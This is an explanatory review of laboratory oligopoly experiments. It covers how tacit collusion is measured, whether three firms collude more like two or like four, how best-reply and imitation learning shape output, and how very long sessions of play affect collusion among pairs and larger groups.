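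The ranking usually reverses when collusion is measured from the competitive outcome, where price equals cost. In one of the four studies, *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000), four sellers offered differentiated goods that cost 2 to make, and the collusive price was 151. The Nash price was 76.5 if sellers chose quantities but only 39.25 if they chose prices. When participants learned only their rivals' average choice, actual prices were close to Nash in both cases, at about 77 for quantity setters and 44 for price setters. On a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the collusive price, the price setters were slightly more collusive, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.01. But when the scale starts at cost, they scored about 0.28 and the quantity setters about 0.5.

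Horstmann found the same reversal across nine studies. Quantity setters scored 0.23 lower than price setters when the benchmark was Nash, but 0.26 higher when it was the competitive outcome. The Nash benchmark is still the right one for measuring restraint, but quantity setting is usually worse for buyers, who care about the price itself.

Altavilla and colleagues (2006) found an exception even to that, in pairs selling differentiated goods. Theory predicted a price of 8 when sellers set prices and 9.6 when they set quantities. When sellers had detailed information about their rivals, the actual prices were about 8.3 and 5.1, respectively.

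Suetens and Potters point out that price setters hold back more than quantity setters mainly in later rounds, after participants have had plenty of time to learn. This counts against one possible explanation for the gap, that the range of allowed choices misleads people. In most of these experiments, the Nash choice is near the bottom of the range, so a participant who picks something in the middle will look collusive when setting a price and aggressive when setting a quantity.

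Another explanation is that a seller who tries to start cooperating usually gives its rival a reason to follow if they set prices, but not if they set quantities. If a rival raises its price, a seller usually profits most by raising its own price too, though perhaps by less. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Quantities are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one seller cuts output, the other can profit by producing more. In the running example, if a rival cuts its output from the Nash level of 33 to the collusive 24.75, a seller's most profitable output rises from 33 to about 37.

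*Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) tested this idea directly and found significantly more cooperation when choices were complements, partly because some pairs reached full cooperation sooner. But its games had only two players, and the four-seller price markets suggest that this advantage isn't enough to sustain collusion in a larger group.

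## Are three firms more like two or like four?

Many of the mergers that worry competition authorities would reduce a market from four firms to three. Horstmann mentions several among mobile phone operators, including Telefónica's purchase of its German rival E-Plus. Such a merger does little to encourage tacit collusion if three firms behave much like four, but it could do a lot if they behave more like two. In a 2013 survey, Potters and Suetens described tacit collusion as frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, which suggests that each extra firm makes a difference.

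Niklas Horstmann, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr tested that claim, first by pooling older experiments and then by running their own. Their conclusion about three and four firms changed between Horstmann's 2016 dissertation and their 2018 article.

### Pooling the older experiments

The researchers found nine studies that varied the number of firms. Fouraker and Siegel's study covers both price and quantity setting, so it counts as two experiments, which makes six on price setting and four on quantity setting. The researchers used the most comparable version of each experiment, generally one in which sellers knew the market's costs and demand and could observe their rivals' choices. This gave 23 average results: ten for two firms, seven for three and six for four.

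Their statistical model allowed the general level of collusion to differ between studies. Markets with two firms were 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than markets with three, on a scale where the benchmark is 0 and full collusion is 100. The figure depended on whether they used prices or profits, and on whether the benchmark was the Nash or the competitive outcome. The estimated difference between three and four firms was close to zero on every measure, ranging from 2 points less collusion with four firms to 5 points more, and was never statistically significant.

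Selecting one version of each experiment could have affected these results. In the easiest version of Bosch-Domènech and Vriend's (2003) quantity-setting experiment, for example, the degree of tacit collusion relative to the Nash benchmark was 0.30 with two firms and −0.18 with three. In a harder version, which the main comparison left out, it was −0.16 with two and −0.11 with three. But when Horstmann averaged all versions of each experiment, the overall pattern was the same.

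Only three of the studies, by Dufwenberg and Gneezy, Davis, and Huck and colleagues, ran both three-firm and four-firm markets. Their average degree of tacit collusion was 0.035 with three firms and 0.049 with four. Horstmann describes a similarly small difference in profits as almost significant, with a p-value of 0.054, but this comes from an approximation that works badly with so few studies. If the number of firms made no difference, all three studies would still show higher profits with four firms one time in eight, so an exact test could never give a p-value below 0.125. For the same reason, the test could not have detected a difference in the expected direction, however consistent the three studies were.

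The full set of 23 results is more informative. It is hard to reconcile with an average fall in collusion of more than about 14 points between three and four firms, on the price-based measure with Nash as the benchmark. But collusion had little room to fall in those three studies, because their three-firm markets were already close to Nash. When sellers of identical goods have competed the price down to about cost, a fourth seller can hardly push it lower.

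*Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) pooled far more evidence, using the 140 papers that reported suitable experiments out of 471 found through economics and law databases and earlier reviews. Engel recorded features of each market, such as its size, how long it ran and what sellers knew, so that a regression could estimate the effect of one feature while controlling for others. But most experiments vary only one or two features, so comparing three firms with four in this pool partly means comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. Horstmann avoided much of this problem by including only studies that each varied the number of firms.

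Engel also measured collusion as the distance from the competitive outcome, so a positive score need not mean restraint. For example, Fouraker and Siegel's trios with partial information score 40 per cent, although their average total output of 48.1 was above the Nash total of 45. Engel's earlier meta-analysis, *How Much Collusion. A Meta-Analysis On Oligopoly Experiments*, also used the distance from Nash. In the 2015 study, Engel found little sign of publication bias, which could have exaggerated the effect of the number of firms.

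### Two, three and four firms in one experiment

None of the older studies compared two, three and four firms under both price and quantity setting. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr therefore ran all six combinations at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

Production cost nothing, and the sellers' products were partial substitutes. If a seller produced q units and its rivals produced R in total, its price was 100 − q − ⅔R. The competitive price is therefore 0 and the collusive price is 50 in every market, and only the Nash price depends on the number of firms.

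Each participant chose a whole number from 0 to 100, which stood for a price in some markets and a quantity in others. The researchers scaled the quantities so that the collusive choice was 50, as it was for prices. They also scaled earnings so that Nash play paid the same in every market. Participants faced the same rivals for 60 rounds, and after each round they saw every rival's price, quantity and profit.

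The 212 students in the dissertation formed 12 markets of each kind, except that one missing participant left only 11 markets with four quantity setters.

| Sellers choose | Firms | Nash price | Average price | Degree of tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 2 | 25.0 | 45.8 | 0.83 |
| Prices | 3 | 16.7 | 36.9 | 0.61 |
| Prices | 4 | 12.5 | 28.8 | 0.43 |
| Quantities | 2 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 0.63 |
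| Quantities | 3 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 0.40 |
| Quantities | 4 | 25.0 | 32.0 | 0.28 |

*The degree of tacit collusion uses Nash prices or quantities as the benchmark. Average prices follow from the degrees that Horstmann reports.*

Collusion falls with each extra firm in both kinds of market, and its level with three firms is roughly midway between the levels with two and four. Individual markets vary widely around these averages, particularly among quantity setters. One pair of quantity setters competed so fiercely that its profit-based score was almost three standard deviations below the average for such pairs. Excluding that pair did not change the conclusions.

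### Why the conclusion changed

Horstmann estimated the effect of each extra firm by combining the price-setting and quantity-setting markets. With Nash as the benchmark, going from two firms to three lowered the degree of tacit collusion by 20 points, a statistically significant drop. Going from three to four lowered it by another 14 points, but with a standard error of 9.5, this fell short of the roughly two standard errors usually needed for significance. Horstmann therefore concluded that markets with three and four firms were indistinguishable.

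Measured against the competitive outcome, the difference between three and four firms was 13 points and clearly significant. Horstmann attributed this to the fall in the Nash price, which lowers scores on this scale even if sellers show as much restraint as before. That explanation fits the quantity setters well, since their average price fell by 6 when the fourth firm was added and the Nash price fell by 5. Among price setters, however, the average price fell by 8 and the Nash price by only 4, so there was already some sign in the first set of data that four price setters were holding back less than three.

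The researchers ran more four-firm markets in May 2016, which brought the total to 16 with price setting and 14 with quantity setting. *Open Access to Telecommunications Infrastructure and Digital Services* (Schnurr, 2016) repeated the analysis with all 240 participants. The difference between three and four firms was now statistically significant, at 19 points with a standard error of 8.7. The difference between two and three firms was still 20 points, so collusion appeared to fall by about the same amount with each added firm from two to four.

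The model and the Nash benchmark were the same in both dissertations, so the new result came from the new data. Most of the change came from three added markets with four quantity setters. The average degree of tacit collusion in such markets fell from 0.280 to 0.206, which means that the added three averaged about −0.07, slightly more competitive than Nash. Among four price setters, the average barely moved, from 0.433 to 0.436. The larger sample also made the estimate more precise, but a difference of 14 points would still not have been significant with the smaller standard error.

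Some caution is warranted. Testing again after adding data creates a second opportunity for a false positive, so the overall risk is somewhat higher than the usual 5 per cent. Schnurr also dropped the profit-based measures. On Horstmann's profit-based measure with Nash as the benchmark, the difference between three and four firms had been only 8 points, with a standard error of 12.

The timing of the sessions is another weakness. All the markets with two or three firms ran in October 2014, and those with four ran in April 2015 and May 2016. The software and instructions stayed the same, but any difference between the students who took part at different times would look like an effect of the number of firms.

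The evidence is also weaker for each kind of market on its own. From the averages and standard deviations that Schnurr reports, the difference between three and four firms is about 1.5 standard errors for price setters and 1.1 for quantity setters. The difference between two and three firms is hardly better established, at about 1.9 and 1.1, but the older experiments also support it, which makes it more secure.

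*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reports that collusion falls both from two firms to three and from three to four. The published article covers 368 participants, including those in a second experiment with unequal firms, compared with 344 in Schnurr's dissertation. The authors acknowledge that earlier studies had not shown three firms to be more collusive than four. Their article is the best single source of evidence that a fourth firm matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Schnurr's estimates are compatible with a fall of about 2 to 36 points between three and four firms, and a similar range between two and three, so collusion may not fall by the same amount at each step.

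### Why did four sellers hold back this time?

Horstmann puts the degree of tacit collusion in the older four-firm markets between −0.20 and 0.08, using Nash profits as the benchmark. In Karlsruhe, it was 0.39 for four price setters and 0.20 for four quantity setters. The price setters earned about 50 per cent more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, while the quantity setters earned only about 7 per cent more, and their results varied so much that this could be chance. The higher collusion in Karlsruhe therefore needs explaining mainly for the price setters.

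The detailed feedback may have helped sellers collude by showing them exactly which rival had cut its price. But Fonseca and Normann's four-firm markets scored only 0.06, even though participants also saw every firm's price and profit.

The differentiated goods may also have mattered. But Dolbear and colleagues used them too, and their four sellers scored −0.04, even though the temptation to undercut was much weaker than in Karlsruhe (a Friedman index of 1.25 compared with 0.44).

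The number of rounds is no better an explanation. Orzen ran 90 rounds and Davis 220, and neither found collusion among four sellers. Collusion also didn't build up over the 60 rounds in Karlsruhe, where the estimated trend was slightly downward.

A combination of these features could still be responsible. Dolbear and colleagues' sellers had little to gain from undercutting, but they played only 15 rounds. Orzen's sellers played for much longer, but undercutting was far more tempting (an index of 0.21). The Karlsruhe price setters were moderately tempted to undercut, played many rounds and had full information about one another.

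The scale on which participants made their choices may also have raised collusion. The collusive choice was always 50, a round number in the middle of the range, so it was an obvious one for sellers to coordinate on without talking. Schnurr explains that keeping it at 50 made it equally easy to find in every market. This makes the comparison between two, three and four firms fair, but it could have raised collusion in all of them. A participant who chose at random would also pick 50 on average and so appear fully collusive. Confusion can't fully explain the results, because participants had 60 rounds to learn and collusion declined only slightly.

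The average prices support the idea that the scale mattered. With two firms, the Nash price was 12.5 higher under quantity setting than under price setting, but the average prices were almost identical, at 45.4 and 45.8. With three firms, the Nash prices were 30 and 16.7, but the average prices were 38.0 and 36.9. Participants seem to have settled at a similar distance from 50 whatever the Nash price was. If so, the high degree of collusion among price setters is partly due to their low Nash price, which makes the gap between the Nash price and the price they settle on larger. An experiment could test this by moving the collusive choice away from 50 and changing nothing else.

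The different levels of collusion may also explain why the older experiments and the new one found different effects from adding a fourth firm. In the older markets, three sellers were already competing at about the Nash level, so their results looked like those of four. In Karlsruhe, three sellers held back a good deal, so a fourth could reduce that restraint. Whether three firms resemble two or four may therefore depend on how easily three can collude in that market.

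## Do sellers copy successful rivals or respond to what rivals did?

Pairs of sellers hold back from competing more often than groups of four, but average prices and outputs don't show how sellers in either group arrive at their choices. Participants probably start with a guess and adjust after seeing how it turned out, rather than solving the game before the first round. How they adjust could determine how competitive the market becomes.

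Most research on this question has compared two simple rules. Under "best reply", a seller chooses what would have been most profitable against its rivals' last choices. Under "imitate the best", it copies whichever firm earned the most in the last round. In a Cournot market, best reply leads to the Nash outcome if play settles at all, while imitation leads to the competitive outcome.

### Why best replies can overshoot

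Cournot suggested the best-reply rule in 1838. In the running example, where the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 1, a seller whose rivals produced R in the last round now produces (99 − R)/2. If all n sellers do this, each unit of the old total counts towards R for n − 1 of them, so

new Q = 99n/2 − ((n − 1)/2) × old Q

The total that reproduces itself is 99n/(n + 1), which is the Nash total. Measuring both totals by their gap from Nash gives a simpler formula:

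new gap = −((n − 1)/2) × old gap

With two sellers, the gap between total output and the Nash total halves each round and changes sign. A pair that starts at 76, which is 10 above the Nash total of 66, goes to 61, 68.5 and 64.75, and soon settles near 66. With three sellers, the gap changes sign but stays the same size, so a market that starts at 84.25 keeps alternating between 84.25 and 64.25. With four, the gap changes sign and grows by half each round. A total that starts at 89.2, again 10 above Nash, goes to 64.2, 101.7, 45.5 and 129.8. Output can't be negative, so the four sellers end up each producing 49.5 units in one round and nothing in the next, repeatedly. Theocharis published this result in 1960.

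Sellers overcorrect because each one responds to the excess as if the others will keep their output unchanged. If four equal sellers are jointly 10 units above the Nash level, each sees its rivals producing 7.5 too many and cuts its own output to 3.75 below its Nash level, which leaves total output 15 units too low.

Output in the four-seller cycle averages 99, the same as the competitive total. A market of four best-repliers could therefore look competitive to someone who saw only its average output.

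Small changes to the rule remove the instability. If sellers move only a fraction k of the way to their best reply, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − k(n + 1)/2, so a market with four sellers converges if k is below 0.8. Fisher showed in 1961 that rising marginal costs can also stabilise the market.

### Do four sellers swing wildly?

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested the prediction with 48 students in Berlin. The students played in twelve markets of four for 40 rounds, with the same demand and cost as the running example. They saw their rivals' total output and had a calculator with a button that found the best reply. In six markets, they could change their output every round. In the other six, a random draw stopped each participant from changing it about a third of the time. Such delays make the best-reply process converge to the Nash equilibrium,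 so only the six markets without them should have been unstable.

Markets with and without delays behaved almost identically. Average total output over the last 20 rounds was 84.0 without delays and 82.6 with them, both slightly above the Nash total of 79.2. Output became steadier over time. In the second half, its standard deviation within a market averaged 8.2 without delays and 10.0 with them, compared with 99 in the predicted cycle.

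Participants avoided the cycle because they rarely followed the rule in full. In the markets without delays, they usually moved at least part of the way towards the best reply, but chose it exactly only about 5 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the time, they moved away from it.

Participants may have been responding to a longer history, but almost half of their adjustments went in the opposite direction to the one predicted by fictitious play. Under this form of belief learning, a seller chooses the best reply to its rivals' average output over all earlier rounds. The rule converges to the Nash equilibrium even with four sellers.

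Huck and colleagues got a better fit by combining best reply with copying the rivals' average output. When every firm copies the average, total output stays the same, so copying steadies the market as partial adjustment does. In the markets without delays, best reply had about 57 per cent of the combined weight. At that weight, each round multiplies the gap between total output and its Nash level by about −0.43, so the swings soon die out. The researchers warned against judging such an improvised theory on one experiment.

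Stability still seems to matter in some markets. In Cox and Walker (1998), pairs of sellers converged to the Nash outcome when it was stable under best reply and almost never came near it when it was not. When Rassenti and colleagues (2000) gave five sellers very different costs, total output settled but individual outputs did not. Georgantzis (2006), in *Testing oligopoly theory in the lab*, describes persistent oscillation around the Nash total as a fairly general finding in quantity-setting experiments.

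Best reply therefore helps explain why so many laboratory markets end up near the Nash total, but it can't explain why some pairs stay well below that total or some larger groups stay well above it.

### Why copying leads to the competitive outcome

Imitation can push output past the Nash level. Suppose four firms each produce 12.375 units, the collusive output, and earn about 613. One of them raises its output to 20, perhaps by mistake. The price falls from 50.5 to about 42.9, and that firm earns about 838 while the others earn about 518. If the others copy it, total output rises to 80 and each firm earns 380, less than it earned at the collusive output.

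Imitation pushes output past the Nash equilibrium. When all four firms produce 19.8, each earns 392. If one raises its output to 24, its profit falls to 374, but each rival's falls to 309. That firm is now the top earner, so the others copy it.

Only the competitive outcome is stable when firms copy their most successful rivals. When each firm produces 24.75, the price equals cost and nobody makes a profit. If one firm expands to 30, the price falls to zero and it loses its full cost of 30, while the others lose only 24.75 each. If one firm cuts back to 20, it earns 95, but the others earn 118 each. In both cases the firm that changed does worse than its rivals, so nobody copies it.

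Vega-Redondo turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1997. Firms in the model copy the output of the most profitable firm but occasionally choose an output at random. As these random choices become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome. This is because one random choice can move the market there from any other output that all the firms share, but it takes at least two to move it away. The theorem describes the very long run, so we can't use it to predict how close a market should get to the competitive outcome in 40 rounds.

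Huck and colleagues proved in their 2000 study of differentiated goods that firms that want to earn more than their rivals reach the same outcome as firms that copy successful rivals. High output alone therefore can't show which of the two participants are doing.

### Changing what sellers can see

The two rules require different information. A seller needs to see each rival's output and profit to imitate the most successful one, but needs to know demand, cost and its rivals' total output to work out a best reply. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) used this difference to test the rules in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, the working version of an article published in 1999. They put 120 students in 30 four-seller markets and varied what the students knew and saw. Each market ran for 40 rounds, with the demand, cost and random delays described above.

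| Knowledge of demand and cost | Feedback about rivals | Average total output | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Total output | 82.6 | 1.04 |
| Complete | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 | 1.16 |
| A few general facts | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 | 1.22 |
| None | None | 93.6 | 1.18 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 | 1.75 |

*Averages over the last 20 rounds. The Nash total is 79.2 and the competitive total is 99. The first row uses the same figures as the markets with delays in the stability experiment. The third row leaves out one market in which a participant produced 99 or 100 units in most of the later rounds.*

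The first two rows give the clearest evidence for imitation because they differ only in feedback. Showing participants what each rival produced and earned raised total output by 9 units, a statistically significant increase. No market colluded successfully in any of the five conditions.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Participants who saw nothing of their rivals can't have copied them, but they still produced 93.6 units. Confusion might explain this, since the allowed range was 0 to 100 and someone who picked a number near the middle would produce about twice the competitive output of 24.75.

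The last row doesn't fit the theory either. When the price is below cost, the smallest producer loses least, so copying the best should have brought output down to about 99. Instead, participants lost money in almost every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that participants had not understood the situation, so they added the version with a few general facts.

Even with full information, few people were pure imitators. Of the 24 participants in the second row, 16 responded to the best reply in statistical tests, 11 to their rivals' average output and only six to the top earner's output. A small minority may therefore have caused most of the extra competition.

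The 2000 experiment repeated the comparison with differentiated goods, in markets where firms set quantities and in markets where they set prices. In the quantity-setting markets, the average price over the last 20 rounds was 52 when firms saw each rival's output and profit, and 76 when they saw only the average output. Every market with the detailed feedback produced more than every market without it. About half of the choices were within 10 per cent of the top earner's last output, while about a third were that close to the most profitable reply to rivals' last outputs.

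Price setters hardly reacted to the extra detail. Their average price was 45 without it and 41 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Huck and colleagues suggest that sellers can easily see that copying a lower price reduces the profit on each unit, while the damage from copying a larger output is less obvious.

In a real industry, publishing rivals' choices can instead raise prices. After the Danish competition authority began publishing individual firms' transaction prices in one industry in October 1993, prices there rose by 15 to 20 per cent.

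### Can people resist copying?

If people imitate because a decision is difficult, they should imitate more when it is harder. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, an early version of their 2003 article, tested this in Barcelona. They ran markets with two and three sellers for 22 rounds at three levels of difficulty, with 18 participants for each combination of market size and difficulty.

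In the easiest version, participants had a clear profit table and unlimited time. In the two harder versions, they had one minute per decision and less convenient information about the market, or almost none about demand. The computer also put a border of asterisks around the most profitable output of the last round, so it was easy to copy.

The researchers expected output in the harder versions to be close to the competitive level by the last two rounds. Bigoni and Fort (2013) report in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* that average output rose with difficulty but stayed far below that level. Only the trios with the least information showed even a weak trend towards it.

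Another 18 participants played the easy version in pairs, but only the player with the higher profit received money, and the two shared it if they tied. In the last two rounds, all 18 chose the competitive output of 30. People could evidently find that output when they had a reason to beat their rival, but most produced less when they were paid according to their own profit.

The range of choices may explain part of the disagreement with the Berlin experiments. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend allowed outputs from 8 to 32, so that the competitive output would be near the top. A confused participant in Barcelona who picked the middle of the range would produce 20, the Nash output for a pair. In Berlin, the middle was 50, far above even the competitive output. The range can't explain the difference between the first two rows of the table, because it was the same in both.

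### Copying the firm that sets a good example

Sellers can imitate a rival other than the top earner. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans considered a rule they called following the exemplary firm, in which a seller copies the firm whose output would give the highest joint profit if everyone chose it.

Suppose three firms produce 20 units each and a fourth produces 12.375. The fourth earns about 329 and the others about 533 each, so a firm that imitates the best earner would produce 20. But if all four produced 20, they would earn 1,520 in total, compared with about 2,450 if all produced 12.375. The fourth firm is therefore the exemplary one, even though it earned the least. When every firm follows the exemplary firm, the market tends towards the collusive outcome.

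Offerman and colleagues tested three-firm markets under three kinds of feedback, each meant to favour a different rule for choosing output, and found the results largely consistent with their predictions. According to Bigoni and Fort's summary, markets tended to reach the competitive outcome only when participants saw their rivals' profits, and collusion was stable only when they saw each rival's output. When participants saw neither, markets settled only at the Nash equilibrium. Detailed feedback can therefore encourage restraint as well as competition, depending on whom people copy.

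The effect on average output was weaker. Huck and colleagues note, in discussing a 1997 version of the study, that output was higher when participants saw each rival's output and profit than when they saw only total output, but not significantly. Total output was at or below the Nash level throughout, so copying the top earner did not make these groups of three as competitive as the Berlin groups of four.

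Copying a successful firm in a different market can also lead to the Nash outcome rather than the competitive one. Suppose two sellers in separate markets each face rivals producing 59.4 units in total. One produces 24 and earns 374, while the other produces 19.8 and earns 392. An imitator who compares the two will choose 19.8, the Nash output, because the seller who produced 24 is no longer being compared with the rivals whose profits it reduced. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) studied imitation both within and across groups, in a game that they did not present to participants as a market. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, list that study among the experiments confirming that imitating the most successful competitor makes markets very competitive.

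### What do participants look at?

People's choices often fit several decision rules, so Bigoni and Fort recorded which information people looked up before choosing. In their experiment, 48 students in Bologna played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds, with 30 seconds for each decision. The price was 81 minus the group's total output and each unit cost 1, so the collusive, Nash and competitive outputs were 10, 16 and 20 units per firm. The screen always showed every firm's profit from the previous round, but participants had to click to see a rival's output, their rivals' total output, their own record or a profit calculator. They could open only one of these at a time.

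In an average round, 68 per cent of participants checked their rivals' total output, which they needed to work out a best reply. Only 41 per cent checked the most successful rival's output, and 45 per cent checked the other rivals' outputs. Interest in individual rivals grew in the second half of the session.

Bigoni and Fort then classified participants by the information they spent the most time on. Twenty-nine fitted best reply or another form of belief learning, 14 fitted copying the average, and two fitted learning from their own experience. Three fitted no category, and none fitted copying the most successful seller.

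Participants' choices were broadly consistent with the information they looked at. On average, they moved about 40 per cent of the way towards the best reply and 38 per cent towards their rivals' average output, but only 6 per cent towards the top earner's output. The 14 who mostly studied individual rivals moved 15 per cent of the way towards the top earner's output. They also produced more, at 18.7 units each, than those who focused on their rivals' total, who produced 16.9.

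Average output was 17.6 units, about 10 per cent above the Nash output of 16. Copying the average can't have caused this, since it leaves the total unchanged, and participants had only a weak tendency to copy the top earner. Round numbers may have contributed, because participants favoured multiples of five, such as the competitive output of 20. Oechssler and colleagues also count this experiment as support for imitation, but it suggests that copying the top earner is a secondary influence on most people.

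### Does either rule explain the number effect?

Imitation plausibly explains output above the Nash level, particularly when sellers see what each rival earns. It less easily explains why pairs show more restraint than larger groups. The table compares the output ratio each rule would produce with the averages from the 2001 review of Cournot experiments.

| Output ratio | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
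|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 1.00 | Alternates around 1 | Swings from 0 to 2.5 |
| Imitate the best | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Follow the exemplary firm | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Average in experiments | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

*The first three rows give the long-run outcome if every firm follows the rule in the running example.*

Vega-Redondo's theorem applies to markets with two firms as well as four. In both, pure imitation would bring total output to 99, which is further above the Nash total with two firms than with four. The theorem therefore predicts that pairs will be the most aggressive relative to Nash, but the experiments found the reverse.

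The 2004 experiment with markets of two to five firms is also evidence against imitation as the reason larger markets collude less. Participants saw only their rivals' total output, so only those in pairs could tell what an individual rival had produced and copy the more successful firm. If copying explained the effect of numbers, pairs should have been more competitive than larger markets, but they were the only markets that colluded.

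When participants know little about the market, even pairs compete at first. Friedman, Huck and colleagues, in *From Imitation to Collusion*, found that prices approached cost within 50 rounds in markets of two and three firms, though behaviour changed when play went on for much longer. Oechssler and colleagues, using the demand and cost of the running example, found that total output over the first 50 rounds averaged about 74 for pairs and 116 for groups of four. Both totals are above the Nash level, and the total for groups of four also exceeds the competitive level, which imitation doesn't predict.

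The number of firms could still affect how quickly imitation changes behaviour. If each seller has a 5 per cent chance of trying something new each round, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent in a pair and 19 per cent in a group of four. Sellers in larger groups would then see more aggressive experiments to copy. This could make larger groups more competitive in a short session, but it would not make pairs produce less than the Nash equilibrium quantity.

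To collude tacitly, sellers need a reason to hold back, and reciprocity is a likely one. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend point out that an observer may be unable to tell blind copying from a deliberate policy of treating a rival as the rival has treated you. But when a rival cuts its output, a seller who reciprocates may do the same, and both then earn more. A seller who copies success won't follow, because the rival earns less than the seller does.

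Reciprocity is also easier to target when there are only two sellers. A seller who raises output to punish a cheat lowers the price for everyone. With two sellers, the only rival this hurts is the cheat, but with four it also hurts the two who held back.

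## Does longer or faster play bring collusion back?

Reciprocity takes time to establish, and most quantity-setting experiments ended after 20 to 60 rounds. Larger groups might learn to limit output if they played more rounds. Faster reactions might also help, because a seller who cheats in an ordinary experiment keeps the gain for a whole round before anyone can respond. Experimenters have tested both ideas, mostly with two or three sellers.

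### Twelve hundred rounds

Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. (This is Daniel Friedman, not the James Friedman of the index.) Their 72 participants were students in Santa Cruz. Half played in pairs and half in trios, and all met new rivals after rounds 400 and 800. They knew almost nothing about demand, but after each round a graph showed what every seller had produced and earned. Each seller's output stayed the same until they clicked on a new one, so participants could pause to think.

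Buyers in these markets spent 120 in total whatever the price, and each unit cost 10 to make, so sellers jointly earned the most by producing the minimum allowed, 0.1 units each. The Nash output was 3 units per seller in pairs and 2.67 in trios. The competitive output, 6 units per seller in pairs and 4 in trios, was also the maximum allowed. Cheating was more tempting than in the running example, as measured by the Friedman index, where lower values mean more temptation. The index was about 0.72 for pairs and 0.49 for trios, compared with 0.89 and 0.75 in the running example.

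After about 50 very competitive rounds, output began to fall. In pairs it fell straight past the Nash level, and the median over the last 400 rounds was 0.28, close to full collusion. The average was higher, at 1.34, because some pairs kept competing. Output in trios fell much more slowly, to an average of 2.01.

The trios had moved only about a quarter of the way from the Nash output to the collusive one, though Friedman and colleagues describe them as deep in collusive territory. Their average output is also weak evidence of restraint, because a seller choosing at random from the allowed range would produce 2.05 on average. The stretches in which every seller earned more than the Nash profit are better evidence. In trios, these lasted an average of 3 rounds in the first 400 rounds and 67 in the last 400. In pairs, they grew from 24 rounds to 174.

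The number of rounds seems to matter more than the time they take. The first 50 rounds in Santa Cruz lasted less than four minutes, but behaviour looked much the same as in earlier experiments where 50 rounds took over an hour.

### How sellers learned to hold back

The students began by imitating the top earner, who was usually the largest producer. In the first 50 rounds, they typically moved about 60 per cent of the way towards that seller's output. By the last 50 rounds, they had largely stopped doing this and moved towards their rivals' average output instead, closing about a third of the gap in pairs and over half in trios.

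They combined this matching with a form of trial and error that Friedman and colleagues call "win-continue, lose-reverse". A seller keeps changing its output in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls.

In the running example, suppose two sellers each produce the Nash output of 33. If one cuts to 32 alone, its profit falls from 1,089 to 1,088, so it raises its output again. If both cut to 32, each earns 1,120, so both keep cutting. Matching keeps the sellers' outputs close together, and trial and error then leads them down towards the collusive output. Matching also punishes a seller who expands and rewards one who returns to a low output, even if nobody intends it to.

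The process is slower in larger groups. If one seller cuts its output and keeps it there while each of the others copies its rivals' average, the gap closes in the next round when there are only two sellers. With three sellers, the gap only halves each round, because each follower is also copying another follower who has not yet caught up. With four, it shrinks by a third each round.

That delay is only a few rounds, far too short to explain how badly the trios coped with cheating. Once collusion broke down, pairs took 68 rounds on average to restore it in the first block of 400 and only 14 in the last. Trios took 86 rounds in the first block and 90 in the last, so they didn't get better at restoring collusion, although they did get better at sustaining it.

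None of this required participants to understand the game. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid students to say which of two outputs would earn more against given rival outputs. Most knew that cheating on a collusive rival would earn more. But when the rivals were producing the Nash output, none of the 24 students asked realised that matching them would earn more than producing a larger amount. If the students didn't know what the Nash output was, they could hardly have been threatening to return to it, as the standard theory assumes.

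### Four sellers over the same distance

Oechssler and colleagues repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six two-seller markets and six four-seller markets. They kept the 1,200 four-second rounds, the graph and the lack of information about demand. But they used the demand and cost of the running example, which put the collusive output inside the allowed range rather than at its edge. Sellers also faced the same rivals throughout, which should have made collusion easier.

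| Market | Collusive output | Nash output | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 401–800 | Rounds 801–1,200 | Degree of tacit collusion, last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, two sellers | 0.10 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Santa Cruz, three sellers | 0.10 | 2.67 | 3.07 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 0.26 |
| Heidelberg, two sellers | 24.75 | 33.00 | 37.24 | 29.52 | 29.29 | 0.45 |
| Heidelberg, four sellers | 12.38 | 19.80 | 29.05 | 22.75 | 22.24 | −0.33 |

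*Average output per seller. The degree of tacit collusion is based on output, with Nash as the benchmark.*

Three of the six pairs sustained the collusive output and the other three settled near Nash, so hardly any pair produced close to the average of 29.29. None of the groups of four became permanently collusive. One came close around round 800 but then returned to the Nash level, and three stayed near the competitive output and never came down to Nash. Output in groups of four fell for about 600 rounds and then showed no significant trend, so there is little sign that a few hundred more rounds would have changed the result.

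All three collusive markets were pairs, but with only six markets of each size, this is not conclusive. If pairs and groups of four were equally likely to collude, it would happen about 9 per cent of the time. The output figures are stronger evidence, since groups of four were still producing 12 per cent more than the Nash output in the last 400 rounds.

### Does the drift depend on ignorance?

Participants in both experiments had little idea how their profits were determined. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that better information hindered collusion. They ran 600 rounds with 36 pairs, using the same collusive, Nash and competitive choices as for pairs in Santa Cruz. After each round, half the pairs also saw a curve showing what they would have earned from every other choice.

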